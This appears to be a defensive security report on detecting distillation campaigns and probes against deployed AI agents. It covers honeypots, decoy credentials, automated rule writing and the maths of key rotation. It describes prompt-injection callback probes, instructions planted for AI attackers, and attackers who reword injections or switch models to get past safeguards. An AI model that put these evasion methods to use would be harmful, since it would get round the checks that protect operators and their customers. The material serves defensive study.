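Some later campaigns sent far fewer requests per account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign the company found in July 2026 that tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. On the two busiest days, 16,000 requests came from more than 4,000 users, or about four each, according to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware. OpenAI then searched for related prompts and found a wider cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

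In the September allegations against Moonshot, the requests were also spread thinly across many accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, but received Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training. Since the prompts came from real customers with different needs, they probably showed little of the repetition that exposed the February campaigns.

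The table compares how heavily each account was used. The figures for Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, assume that all the exchanges in that row came from the 273 accounts Anthropic counted.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
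| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 days | About 2 |

A limit of 100 requests per account per day would have slowed the first two campaigns and probably had almost no effect on the other three. A limit of five a day would have affected Xiaomi and Moonshot's relay, but few customers would pay for a service that restrictive.

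Per-account limits can still make a large campaign more expensive, because a prober who wants *N* requests a day under a daily limit of *L* needs at least *N*/*L* accounts. At 100 a day, Alibaba's 3 million requests would have taken 30,000 accounts instead of about 3,500. A prober who needs only a few thousand answers can stay under almost any usable limit. Limits work better once the provider has linked the accounts, because it can then apply one limit to the whole group. Moonshot's relay averaged about six requests a day per account, but the group sent about 30,000.

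Identity checks can raise the price of additional accounts, which also matters. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories it said probers exploited most often. It can now also require users to prove their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country. Probers who use a stolen API key avoid much of this expense because the real customer has already opened and paid for the account, and banning that account punishes the customer for the theft.

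A high volume of requests doesn't prove copying. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that had Claude write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks for fake profiles on dating apps. Anthropic banned the studio for deceiving its users, but the studio used the messages for conversation, not to train a model.

### When a new model version attracts copying

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

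Replacing a model can disrupt someone looking for an input that gets past its filters, but MiniMax wanted good answers to train on, and the new model gave it better ones. A provider could use the switch to help link accounts if many of them change models at the same moment. This is weak evidence on its own, because ordinary customers also try a new model on the day it comes out.

Stronger protections on a new model may instead move copying to other models, including older ones the same company still offers. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after Fable's safeguards made the results worse. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

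### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic names the kinds of signals it used, but outsiders would need its logs to test its conclusions. OpenAI's claims are also hard to check. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence when it linked part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July researchers had already criticised the lack of evidence for US claims about Kimi K3.

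The allegations make several claims, each needing different evidence. A provider can use its logs to show quite convincingly that thousands of accounts acted together. Showing that a particular company controlled the accounts is harder, especially when several companies use the same proxies. To show that the company trained a model on the answers, the provider usually has to infer what happened on the company's own computers. The SenseTime case may be an exception, because Anthropic says the company used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. If the logs are genuine, they are much stronger evidence than a match between traffic and a product launch.

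The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and NDTV Profit points out that cheaper rivals could undercut the company as it prepares to sell shares to the public. The US agencies name the three companies Anthropic named in February and three others, but they present the matter as a threat to US technological leadership. These interests don't make the allegations false, but they do make an independent check more valuable. Publishing the logs would expose customers and show probers which signs to hide, but an outside auditor could examine the logs in confidence.

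Critics also object that the companies making these complaints trained their own models on other people's work. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. In 2023, Anthropic argued to the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works is fair use, partly because it does not prevent the sale of the originals. A copied model, however, can compete directly with the original, although many writers would say that AI-generated text competes with their work too. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their use of others' work differed from what they accuse the Chinese companies of doing, and received no answer before publication. US companies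 have also been accused of unauthorised distillation. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* cites OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to using its models' output to train those of his company xAI. The objection affects how much sympathy the providers deserve, but not whether their detection works.

### Privacy and mistaken links

To find accounts that share a payment card or an internet address, a provider has to collect and compare these details for all its customers, because it doesn't know beforehand who is copying. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. The same methods could identify a journalist or dissident who uses a proxy because their country blocks the service. Sharing the signals with other companies and with governments, as both Anthropic and the US agencies recommend, increases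 that danger.

Moonshot's alleged relay also exposed people who had never chosen to use Claude. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to analyse one person's movements. An engineer's requests contained working credentials from several large Chinese companies. If Anthropic's account is correct, Moonshot caused these leaks, but Anthropic could describe them only because it could see what the users had sent. Anthropic also argues in the report that a provider has to retain some data to identify misuse. Keeping data for less time would protect customers better, but would leave less history for detecting a slow campaign.

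A mistaken link can lead a company to close an innocent user's account. In *Account Deactivated for "Distillation"* (2026), a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user says OpenAI closed an account used only for study and everyday work. The user had appealed and was still waiting three days later. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the complaint is justified, but someone whose account is closed at least knows there is a decision to appeal. Help Net Security reports that the US agencies recommend some responses that would be harder to notice, including sending suspected copiers to a less capable model without telling them. An innocent customer treated this way would keep paying for worse answers and might never find out why.

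## Recognising probes against deployed agents

Someone who probes a chatbot learns mainly from its replies. An agent can also open files, search databases and contact other computers, so a prober can find out what the agent can reach by getting it to try. Each attempt leaves an entry in the tool-call log, but ordinary work can leave very similar entries.

### Signals and their innocent causes

A prober might begin by asking the retailer's agent from the first example for a list of its tools. That request alone is weak evidence of probing. Many companies connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard, and an agent using it normally asks which tools exist before it picks one. In SC Media's *AI agents are already exploring your network*, the security engineer Harshad Sadashiv Kadam argues that an agent mapping a company's systems can send exactly the same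 requests as one doing its job.

Kadam recommends looking at the order of events instead. A prober tends to list the tools, test what they do, try different inputs and eventually try to get credentials. The retailer's agent usually looks up one order and then answers a question or issues a refund. A session that opens 40 orders without resolving anything therefore stands out, although an accountant checking last month's refunds would produce the same pattern.

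| Signal | Legitimate activity that also produces it | What may tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for hidden instructions or a tool list | A new user asks what the agent can do, or a program lists the tools when it connects | Whether the session goes on to a normal task |
| A run of permission errors | Someone gave the agent a new role and forgot a permission | Whether the errors concern one service or many |
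| Reading without completing a task | An audit, or a search that only needs an answer | Whether anyone assigned that work |
| Access to files outside the task | A coding agent loads a shared software library | Whether the files hold credentials |
| Calls to unknown addresses | A web search or a software update | Whether the address came from a stranger's text |

Some of these signals are easy to turn into a rule. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, describes a rule for coding agents that counts the files an agent reads outside its project folder and raises an alarm if there are any. Arize tried it on ten made-up normal sessions and one that imitated credential theft, and the rule caught all seven outside reads in the theft. The test shows that the code works, but it doesn't give a realistic false positive rate, because Arize wrote the normal sessions to stay inside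 the project. Real agents also read caches and installed libraries. Arize suggests exempting those folders, but a prober could then read files there without triggering the rule.

The rule also covers only what an agent does through its own tools. Arize developed it after attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor, in May 2026. The malicious version was available for 18 minutes, ran on about 6,000 developers' machines and stole the credentials stored there. It read the credential files without going through an agent, so Arize's monitor would have missed the theft, as the company acknowledges.

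### Scanning in the field

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning For Your AI Deployments and Middleware* applies these ideas to two real scanning campaigns. Zenity, which sells security for agents, took its data on the campaigns from GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*. GreyNoise runs honeypots, servers that exist only to attract attackers and record what they do. Its honeypots for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

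About 88% of those sessions came from two internet addresses over eleven days. The senders tried at least 73 model endpoints, the addresses at which a server accepts requests for a particular model. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for misconfigured servers that would give them free access to commercial models. Their prompts were deliberately dull, mostly a one-word greeting, which the honeypots received 32,716 times, and simple general-knowledge questions. Any reply confirms that a model is there, and its style may help to identify which one. A greeting gives a content filter nothing to block, but few ordinary customers request dozens of different models from one server. GreyNoise attributes this campaign to professional attackers because both addresses were previously the source of attempts to exploit more than 200 known software flaws.

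The other campaign used callback servers, as the attack on Perplexity did. Each request contained the address of one of these servers, and a connection to it would prove that a stranger's input could make the target connect to an outside server. These attempts peaked at 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. They came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attempts had the same technical fingerprint, so the senders probably used the same software.

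GreyNoise thinks the probes probably came from security researchers or bug bounty hunters, since this is a standard way to test for the flaw. Zenity Labs thinks attackers are more likely but does not explain why. An operator usually can't tell from the logs who sent the probes, and doesn't need to know before fixing the flaw.

Zenity separates "passive prompt probing", in which the agent only produces text, from attempts that lead to an outbound request. If a callback address appears in the logs only in a user's message, someone has tried the attack. If it also appears in the inputs to a tool call, the agent has acted on the message. If the connection was completed, the prober has confirmation and may return with a more harmful attack. The danger is greater in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building agents with little code, because operators often store company credentials in the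 tools. A successful callback there may mean that the prober can reach internal data as well as the internet.

The report explains where to find this evidence on three platforms. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore sends its records to CloudWatch, Amazon's logging service. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry uses Application Insights, which the operator must connect first. Copilot Studio keeps whole conversations in a database table. By default, AgentCore doesn't log the user's IP address, and Application Insights records it as zeros. Operators therefore can't check GreyNoise's list of hostile addresses against either log unless they changed the settings beforehand.

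Zenity recommends searching all records for known callback domains, of which GreyNoise saw 580, and listing every unapproved outside host. The domain search misses a prober who registers a new domain. The list of unapproved hosts would catch that prober, but for an agent that searches the web it would also include many harmless sites. Searching for the prompts that GreyNoise recorded would be worse, and Zenity warns that it would probably have a high false positive rate.

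GreyNoise's honeypots imitated model servers, so its figures don't show how often the same people probed agents with tools. Zenity has also set up decoy agents, which it describes in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*. A press release on 01net, *New research exposes how threat actors are hijacking AI infrastructure*, reports that Zenity's sensors recorded hundreds of attack attempts over six weeks. The attempts ranged from reconnaissance to trying to escape the sandbox, the closed environment where an agent runs its code.

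### What Google Cloud's detectors cover

An operator can also rely on detection by the company that hosts the agent. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists the detectors in one such service, which is still in preview. Some monitor the programs that run in the agent's environment and report known attack tools, commands that search for passwords or private keys, attempts to escape the sandbox, and connections that hand control to a remote computer. A machine learning model also checks whether Bash and Python scripts are malicious.

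Other detectors search the platform's logs for an agent that scans a network for open ports, triggers permission errors across several services, looks up its own permissions or copies database records out of the organisation. Google rates most of the early signs as less serious than the later ones. By default, port scanning is low severity and permission errors are medium. An agent's lookup of its own permissions is rated low if it was allowed and high if it wasn't, while copying records to an outside table is always high. These ratings make sense because many early signs are innocent, but an operator who reads only the high-severity alerts may learn of a theft without having noticed the probing that led to it.

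None of the listed detectors covers requests for hidden instructions or tool lists, or sessions that read a lot without finishing a task. Someone could question the retailer's agent for hours without triggering any of them, as long as the agent only answered in text. Google mentions separate detectors for general AI threats, which may give its customers some protection.

The service may also miss very short sessions, because the process that watches the agent's environment can take up to a minute to start. The service keeps no data unless it identifies an incident. This is good for privacy, but an operator who hears about a new kind of probing has to search the ordinary logs to check whether it happened earlier.

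### Decoys

Decoys, such as the fake database key suggested earlier, avoid much of this ambiguity because legitimate users don't need them. The operator creates a key that looks real but opens nothing of value, leaves it where a thief would search, and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. The alert works however the thief got the key. Arize points out that a fake key on the machines attacked in May 2026 would have raised an alarm as soon as the attackers tried it. The alarm would not have gone off if they had copied the key without trying it.

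A decoy tool appears in an agent's tool list with a tempting description, but only records who calls it. Kadam reports that in early deployments, automated scanners and AI-driven clients called such tools within minutes, and no legitimate workflow did. He gives no counts, so the claim about legitimate workflows is hard to assess. Legitimate agents also choose tools by their descriptions, and one that can't find the right tool may well try the decoy. Fake keys can also cause false alarms, for example when a company's own security software finds one and tests it.

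Kadam therefore suggests two stages. Calling the decoy tool counts as reconnaissance, and the operator treats the session as hostile only if it then uses a fake credential planted for that purpose. Suppose one legitimate session in 1,000 calls the decoy tool by mistake, and one in 100 of those then tries the credential. The false positive rate is one in 100,000, or about ten false alarms per million sessions. However, the serious alarm comes later, and a prober who stops after the first stage never triggers it.

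The lack of legitimate use can also give a decoy away. A prober who can read the surrounding code may notice that no program loads the key, or that the tool returns the same answer whatever the input. The operator can make a decoy more convincing by mentioning it in other files, but this also makes a legitimate agent more likely to find it and try it. Kadam also recommends rotating decoys, which should help if probers have learned to recognise the old ones.

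In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put a fake vulnerable server on the internet for about three months to count AI-driven attackers. According to *Hunting for AI Hackers*, which describes the same project, they made the server easy to find through search engines that hackers use and planted instructions inside it. An ordinary attack program ignores such text, but a language model may read and obey it. The researchers also timed each visitor's responses, since a language model usually takes longer than a simple program to choose its next command, but less time than a person.

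The server recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, and Reworr and Volkov identified eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts. Nobody knows how many other agents visited and ignored the planted text, so the experiment can't give a detection rate. The count dates from January 2025, so it is a poor guide to how common such attackers are now. As developers train models to resist prompt injection, planted instructions will probably catch fewer agents. A fake key doesn't have this weakness, because it catches anyone who tries to use it.

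### From an alarm to an action

An automated attack may finish before an analyst has read the first alert. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) tested whether a language model could investigate an alert and stop the attack without waiting for a person. They simulated a small company network and an attack modelled on DarkSide, a ransomware group. The attacker scanned the network, spread between computers, set up a channel for remote commands and copied files out.

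When a sensor raised an alarm, the system gave the model limited access to the logs. The model could make a fixed number of searches and then had to report, in a set format, whether it had confirmed an attack, what evidence it had found, and which address and port to block. An ordinary program applied the block only after checking that every required field was there and that the requested action was on a short list.

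The researchers restricted the model to these typed actions because they did not want its prose to control the network directly. A sentence such as "block the suspicious host" doesn't specify which computer to block, on which port or for whom. The model also reads logs that an attacker can influence, for instance by giving a program a name that contains instructions. If such a name misleads the model, the model still can't delete files or change passwords, because the only action on the list is a network block, but it could block the wrong thing, such as a server the whole company uses. The researchers planned a further check that the target appears in the logs the model read, but in these trials they ran it only afterwards.

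In one trial, normal monitoring traffic and the attacker's commands went to the same internet address on different ports. Blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring. The model compared the programs and ports involved, and the system blocked only the attacker's port.

The attack was contained in 13 of the 18 trials. In four others, the model's report failed validation, and in one the model submitted a valid report but decided to take no action.

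| Model | Attack contained | Report failed validation | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the successful trials, the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. By then the attacker had infected one computer and taken no files. In the five failed trials, the attacker infected seven computers and took four files. The strict report format contributed to these failures. In one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer, so the system did nothing. Barbieri and colleagues defend ignoring the earlier reports, arguing that the model's conclusion may have changed since it wrote them. Asking the model once more for a final report might have prevented some of these failures at little risk.

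The experiment has no comparison with a model that acts on free text, so it doesn't establish that typed actions improve the results. It also has no trials without an attack, so it doesn't show how often the models would block legitimate activity. Update services and antivirus software can look like an attacker's command channel, and a nightly backup can look like data theft. The alarms came from late stages of the attack, and a model that reliably blocks a command channel might be much worse at recognising a probe from a few permission errors or a request for a tool list.

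### Adjusting settings to the current risk

Blocking is a drastic response when the signal is weak. *Adaptive Hardening of Large Language Model Security* (Namer and Maltzman, 2024) proposes changing a language model's security settings as the risk changes. A separate model, trained on various kinds of prompt attack, examines the conversation and the current threats and selects a set of controls. This is meant to spare most users the delay and expense of the strictest checks, and the operator constant manual tuning.

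For example, the retailer's agent could issue small refunds by itself in a normal session. If a user asks for its hidden instructions, it might then need a person's approval for every refund. After repeated permission errors, it might lose access to the order database until the session ends. These limits would slightly delay an innocent customer, which is much less harmful than closing their account.

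Namer and Maltzman published the idea as a technical disclosure, a format for describing inventions that requires no test results. One likely problem is that a prober can notice when the settings change and learn what triggers the change, much as people attacking image classifiers learn from rejected queries. Another is that someone could set off alarms on purpose. If the stricter settings apply to all customers, a few suspicious sessions would slow the whole service, so it is safer to limit the change to the session or account that caused it.

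### Writing new rules after an attack

Stricter settings don't help if none of the available filters recognises the attack. The operator then needs a new detection rule, preferably before other attackers copy the method. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe how the technology company Cisco does this. Every night, its system collects new research papers and security reports about attacks on language models, and gives each one a priority score from 0 to 5:

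*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3.

*T* is the importance of the attack technique, *M* the importance of the affected models, *S* the credibility of the source and *E* how easy the attack is to carry out and to write a rule for. Analysts review the reports that score above a threshold. Credibility counts as much as the technique, so with *M* = *E* = 4, a top-rated technique (*T* = 5) from a source with a credibility of 1 scores 3.3, while a moderate technique (*T* = 3) from a fully trusted source scores 4. Cisco gives a lower credibility score to papers that haven't been peer reviewed, but researchers often publish new attacks in such papers.

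For an urgent threat, an analyst writes a rule that looks for particular patterns of text. The rule misses rewordings that a trained detection model might catch, but its effects are easier to predict and it needs no retraining. Cisco first runs the rule on all its stored prompts to see what else it would block, then tests it with the complete system and releases it to customers gradually. Updating a detection model takes days to weeks. For part of that time, the new version runs on real traffic beside the old one, but doesn't block anything. Cisco keeps earlier versions available so it can quickly undo a bad update.

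These precautions are sensible because a faulty rule can interrupt many customers' work at once. But Swanda and colleagues report no detection rates and don't say how long a rule takes to reach customers, so readers can't judge whether the process is fast enough.

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rules for detecting attacks. It checks the text that an agent reads, first with simple rules and then with a language model. When an attack gets through, another part of the system uses that example to write a new rule, then tests the rule. The rule must match every example of the attack and may flag no more than one of five harmless texts.

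Five texts are far too few to establish a low false positive rate. A rule that flags 5% of all harmless text would pass this part of the test about 98% of the time. The researchers therefore added another filter to remove overly broad rules. In their main experiment, CAITLYN made 77 attempts to write rules and accepted 24, of which only four survived the filter.

With those four rules, the attack success rate fell from 77–79.5% to 38.5–39.5% across three agents. The 200 test attacks included the 100 from which CAITLYN had drawn its examples, so the test was partly on familiar material. Nearly all the improvement came from three of the nine types of attack, which almost stopped working. Four other types still succeeded at least 83% of the time, and the remaining two had never worked, even on unprotected agents.

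Liang and colleagues also ran a stricter experiment, with 100 attacks that CAITLYN had not used as examples. The detection rate rose from 16% to 30%, and the false positive rate stayed at 1.6%. Ten of the 14 additional detections were e-mail attacks of a type that had failed against all three agents even when they had no defence, so even this gain is smaller than it looks.

False positives also depend heavily on the setting. CAITLYN's original rules blocked no harmless tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, but on another benchmark, where harmless conversations resemble attacks, they blocked 13% to 19% of those conversations, depending on the agent.

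To test CAITLYN against an adaptive attacker, the researchers showed another language model the four new rules and let it try five times to reword each attack that CAITLYN had blocked. Of 113 blocked attacks, 50 could not be reworded because the rules matched the attacker's target itself, such as a web address. The model got 38 of the other 63 past the rules. CAITLYN then wrote one more rule, which caught all 38, but the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2%.

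By default, CAITLYN waits an hour between attempts to write rules and makes at most ten attempts a day, so that an attacker can't run up the operator's costs by triggering them constantly. An attacker who needs only a few minutes to find a new wording could therefore spend most of the day using wordings that the rules don't yet cover.

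## How much rotation slows a search

An operator who can't write new rules fast enough can instead keep rotating parts of the system, which security researchers call a moving target defence. How much this helps depends on how the prober searches. Changing a secret sets back a prober who guesses at random only a little, but it can wipe out almost all the progress of one who works the secret out piece by piece. The basic results predate chatbots and come from research on web servers, passwords and keys.

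### Guessing a memory address

Some break-ins exploit a programming error that lets an overlong input overwrite part of a program's memory. The attacker can then make the program jump to code that serves the attack, but needs to know that code's address. Address-space randomisation makes the address harder to find by loading parts of the program at random addresses each time it starts. Jumping to a wrong address usually crashes the program.

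*On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) measured how long this protection lasts. The researchers attacked Apache, a widely used web server, on a Linux system that chose one of 65,536 (2¹⁶) positions for the code they needed. When a wrong guess crashed one of the helper processes that handle Apache's requests, the server started another with the same addresses, so the researchers could try the positions without repeating any. A correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds instead of closing at once.

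In ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds, ranging from 29 to 810. An average attack needs about 32,768 guesses, but each guess uses only about 200 bytes of network traffic, and the server handled up to 150 at a time.

Shacham and colleagues calculated that choosing new addresses after every guess would only double the average number of guesses an attacker needs. At the same speed, the attack would take about seven minutes instead of three and a half.

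### Why the gain is at most a factor of two

Suppose a secret has *N* equally likely values and stays the same. A prober who never repeats a guess is equally likely to find it on the first guess, the second, or any other up to the last, so the average is

(1 + 2 + … + *N*)/*N* = (*N* + 1)/2.

If the operator redraws the secret after every guess, a wrong guess no longer rules anything out. Let *E* be the average number of guesses needed. The prober always makes one guess, and with probability 1 − 1/*N* it fails and the search starts over. So *E* = 1 + (1 − 1/*N*)*E*, which gives *E* = *N*. Compared with a fixed secret, redrawing multiplies the average number of guesses by 2*N*/(*N* + 1), which is always less than two.

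An operator can get most of this gain without rotating after every guess. If the secret changes after every *m* guesses, the prober needs *N* − (*m* − 1)/2 guesses on average. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so the average is 5,000.5 guesses if the code never changes and 9,500.5 if it changes every 1,000 guesses. Changing the code after every guess raises the average to 10,000, only about 5% more.

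Rotation helps even less against a prober who can make only a few guesses. With 1,000 guesses at a four-digit code, the chance of success is 10% if the code is fixed and 9.5% if it changes after every guess. With 10,000 guesses, enough to try every code, rotation lowers the chance of success from 100% to 63%.

Making the secret longer works much better than rotating it, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible values. Shacham and colleagues noted that using 20 random bits instead of 16 would make their attack take 16 times as long, which is still only about an hour. They expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 bits available, and searching 40 bits at the speed of their experiment would take about 115 years. An API key with 128 random bits is far too long to guess, whether or not anyone rotates it. The reason to rotate such a key is that it might leak, and the researchers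 acknowledge that frequent re-randomisation limits the damage from leaks.

Limiting the rate of guesses can also lengthen a search more than rotation does. The researchers considered a program that reacts to ten crashes within a minute. An attacker can avoid triggering it by making nine guesses a minute, but the search then takes about two and a half days on average, roughly 1,000 times as long as before. Redrawing the addresses after every guess would double that to five days.

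However, Shacham and colleagues doubted that such a watcher could do much once it raised an alarm. An administrator would need longer than 216 seconds to work out what was happening. If the watcher shut down the server automatically, anyone could take the site offline by deliberately causing crashes. They cite an estimate from 2000 that an hour offline cost Amazon about $180,000. Blocking the sender's address would fail against an attacker with thousands of hijacked computers, just as banning accounts fails against a proxy network.

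### Searches that build on partial answers

The factor of two applies only if a wrong guess reveals nothing except that it was wrong. Suppose a faulty lock has a four-digit code and confirms each digit separately. A prober can find the digits one at a time, which takes (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 guesses per digit on average, or 22 for the whole code. If the code changes after every guess, a confirmed digit is immediately out of date. The prober then has to guess all four digits at once, which takes 10,000 guesses on average, about 450 times as many as without rotation.

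The table compares the faulty lock with one that only accepts or rejects the whole code. The prober starts just after the code changes. Unless the code changes after every guess, the prober works on the faulty lock one digit at a time and starts again whenever the code changes.

| Code changes after | Average guesses, ordinary lock | Average guesses, faulty lock |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5,000.5 | 22 |
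| 40 guesses | 9,980.5 | 22 |
| 20 guesses | 9,990.5 | 46 |
| 10 guesses | 9,995.5 | 475 |
| 1 guess | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Changing the code every 40 guesses doesn't protect the faulty lock, because the prober never needs more than 40. The average number of guesses rises steeply only when the code usually changes before the prober finishes. For an accumulating search like this one, an operator therefore needs to know roughly how long it takes before choosing how often to rotate.

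Many of the searches described earlier accumulate information. The attacks on image classifiers improve one picture step by step, and someone can extract a system prompt a sentence at a time. At the speed of the burst against Perplexity, an attack on an image classifier that needs 14,700 queries would take four minutes, so replacing the classifier every hour would often be too late. It may be better to rotate after a set number of suspicious queries than at fixed intervals, although a prober can then force the operator to rotate constantly.

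Programs with randomised addresses have the same timing problem when attackers can learn about the layout during the attack. *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for an attack that reuses a program's own code even after the defender has shuffled that code in small pieces.

Distillation also accumulates, but rotation can't take back the answers a developer has already collected.

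### Attacks that survive a rotation

So far, a rotation has made everything the prober knew about the old secret useless, but some attacks transfer to the new configuration. Let *C* be the cost of finding an attack, in queries, money or time, and *t* the probability that it still works after a rotation. A prober who wants to keep access through *R* rotations pays *C* at the start, and again each time the attack stops working. On average this happens *R*(1 − *t*) times, so the expected cost is

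*C*(1 + *R*(1 − *t*)).

| Chance of surviving a rotation (*t*) | Expected cost over 10 rotations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11*C* |
| 0.5 | 6*C* |
| 0.9 | 2*C* |
| 0.99 | 1.1*C* |

With *t* = 0.9, the prober has to repeat the search only once, on average, for every ten rotations. Rotating more often makes more work for the operator but adds little to the prober's. It would be more useful to make each new configuration differ enough from the last to lower *t*. For a language model, the operator can check this by trying old attacks against the changed system and counting how many still work.

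A prober can also choose attacks that are likely to survive rotation. Suppose an attack tailored to one configuration takes effort *C* to develop and never survives a rotation, while a more general one takes 3*C* and survives 90% of the time. The tailored attack takes less effort for a single use, but maintaining a working attack through ten rotations takes 11*C* with tailored attacks and an average of 6*C* with general ones. Frequent rotation therefore gives probers a reason to look for general attacks.

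The formula assumes that every new search takes the full effort, which is often an overestimate because the old attack can be a good starting point. This effect can be large for passwords. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) studied the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at the researchers' university, which made users change their passwords regularly. The old password never worked after a change, but many users had altered it only slightly, for instance by raising a number by one. The researchers therefore wrote a program that tried such alterations, starting with those that succeeded most often.

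With unlimited guesses, the program found the new password from an old one in 41% of accounts, in less than three seconds each. On a live login page that allows only a few attempts, it would have succeeded in 17% of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average. If finding a password from scratch takes work *C*, and finding its replacement takes practically no work 41% of the time and *C* otherwise, the expected work to find the original password and ten replacements is about 6.9*C*, instead of 11*C*.

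The savings also vary between accounts. The program found the next password for 63% of accounts whose owners had made such small alterations before. An attacker with many stolen passwords can therefore keep the accounts of people with predictable habits and abandon the others. Random keys don't have this problem, but a new system prompt or model may, since it is often an edited copy of the old one.

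### A game of stolen keys

Rotation has a different purpose when someone may already have obtained a secret without being noticed. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models the question of how often to replace the secret as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a key. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, which has a fixed cost. The defender's move might be to replace the key, and the attacker's to steal the new one. Neither player sees the other's moves. They find out who had control only when they move themselves, and the move is wasted if they already had it. Each player tries to maximise the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

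The simplest strategy is to move at regular intervals, starting at a random time. Suppose the defender moves *a* times per hour and the attacker *b* times, with *a* at least as large as *b*. The defender's moves divide time into intervals of 1/*a* hours, and the attacker moves in any one of them with probability *b*/*a*. On average the theft comes halfway through, so the attacker has control for the remaining half. The attacker's share of the time is therefore

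(*b*/*a*) × ½ = *b*/(2*a*).

If the attacker moves more often than the defender, the attacker's share is 1 − *a*/(2*b*). The table applies both formulas to an attacker who returns every 48 hours to steal the current key.

| Time between rotations | Attacker's share of the time | Rotations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 86% | About 4 |
| 48 hours | 50% | 15 |
| 24 hours | 25% | 30 |
| 12 hours | 12.5% | 60 |
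| 6 hours | 6.25% | 120 |
| 1 hour | 1% | 720 |

Going from daily to six-hourly rotation takes 90 extra rotations a month and reduces the attacker's share by almost 19 percentage points. Going from six-hourly to hourly rotation takes 600 more a month and reduces the share by only about five points. Detection can save some of these rotations. If the operator detects half of all thefts as they happen and immediately replaces the key, the attacker's share under daily rotation falls from 25% to 12.5%. Rotating twice a day gives the same share, but detection needs only one extra rotation every four days, as long as there are no false alarms.

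Each rotation also carries a penalty, which the game measures in hours of control. If the penalty is *k*₀ hours, the defender's best rate against a slow enough attacker is √(*b*/(2*k*₀)). Against the 48-hour attacker, a defender with a one-hour penalty does best by rotating about every ten hours. If automation cuts the penalty to a quarter of that, 15 minutes, the best interval halves to about five hours.

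### When the attacker gives up

An attacker who sees the defender rotate more often will also reconsider. In the game's equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their own rate alone. If an attack costs *k*₁ hours of control and the defender's moves are cheaper than the attacker's, the equilibrium rates are

*a* = 1/(2*k*₁) and *b* = *k*₀/(2*k*₁²).

Suppose a rotation costs one hour and a theft costs 12. The defender then rotates the key every 24 hours, and the attacker steals it every 12 days and holds it for about 4% of the time. That time is worth exactly what the thefts cost, so the attacker gains nothing overall. The defender keeps 92% of the key's value after subtracting the cost of the rotations. If the costs are swapped, the attacker gets the 92% and the defender gains nothing. If the costs are equal, both act equally often and neither gains anything.

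If the defender rotates even slightly faster than the equilibrium rate, the attacker does best by stopping. With rotations less than 2*k*₁ hours apart, a theft at a random moment gives the attacker control for less than *k*₁ hours on average, which is too little to make the theft worthwhile.

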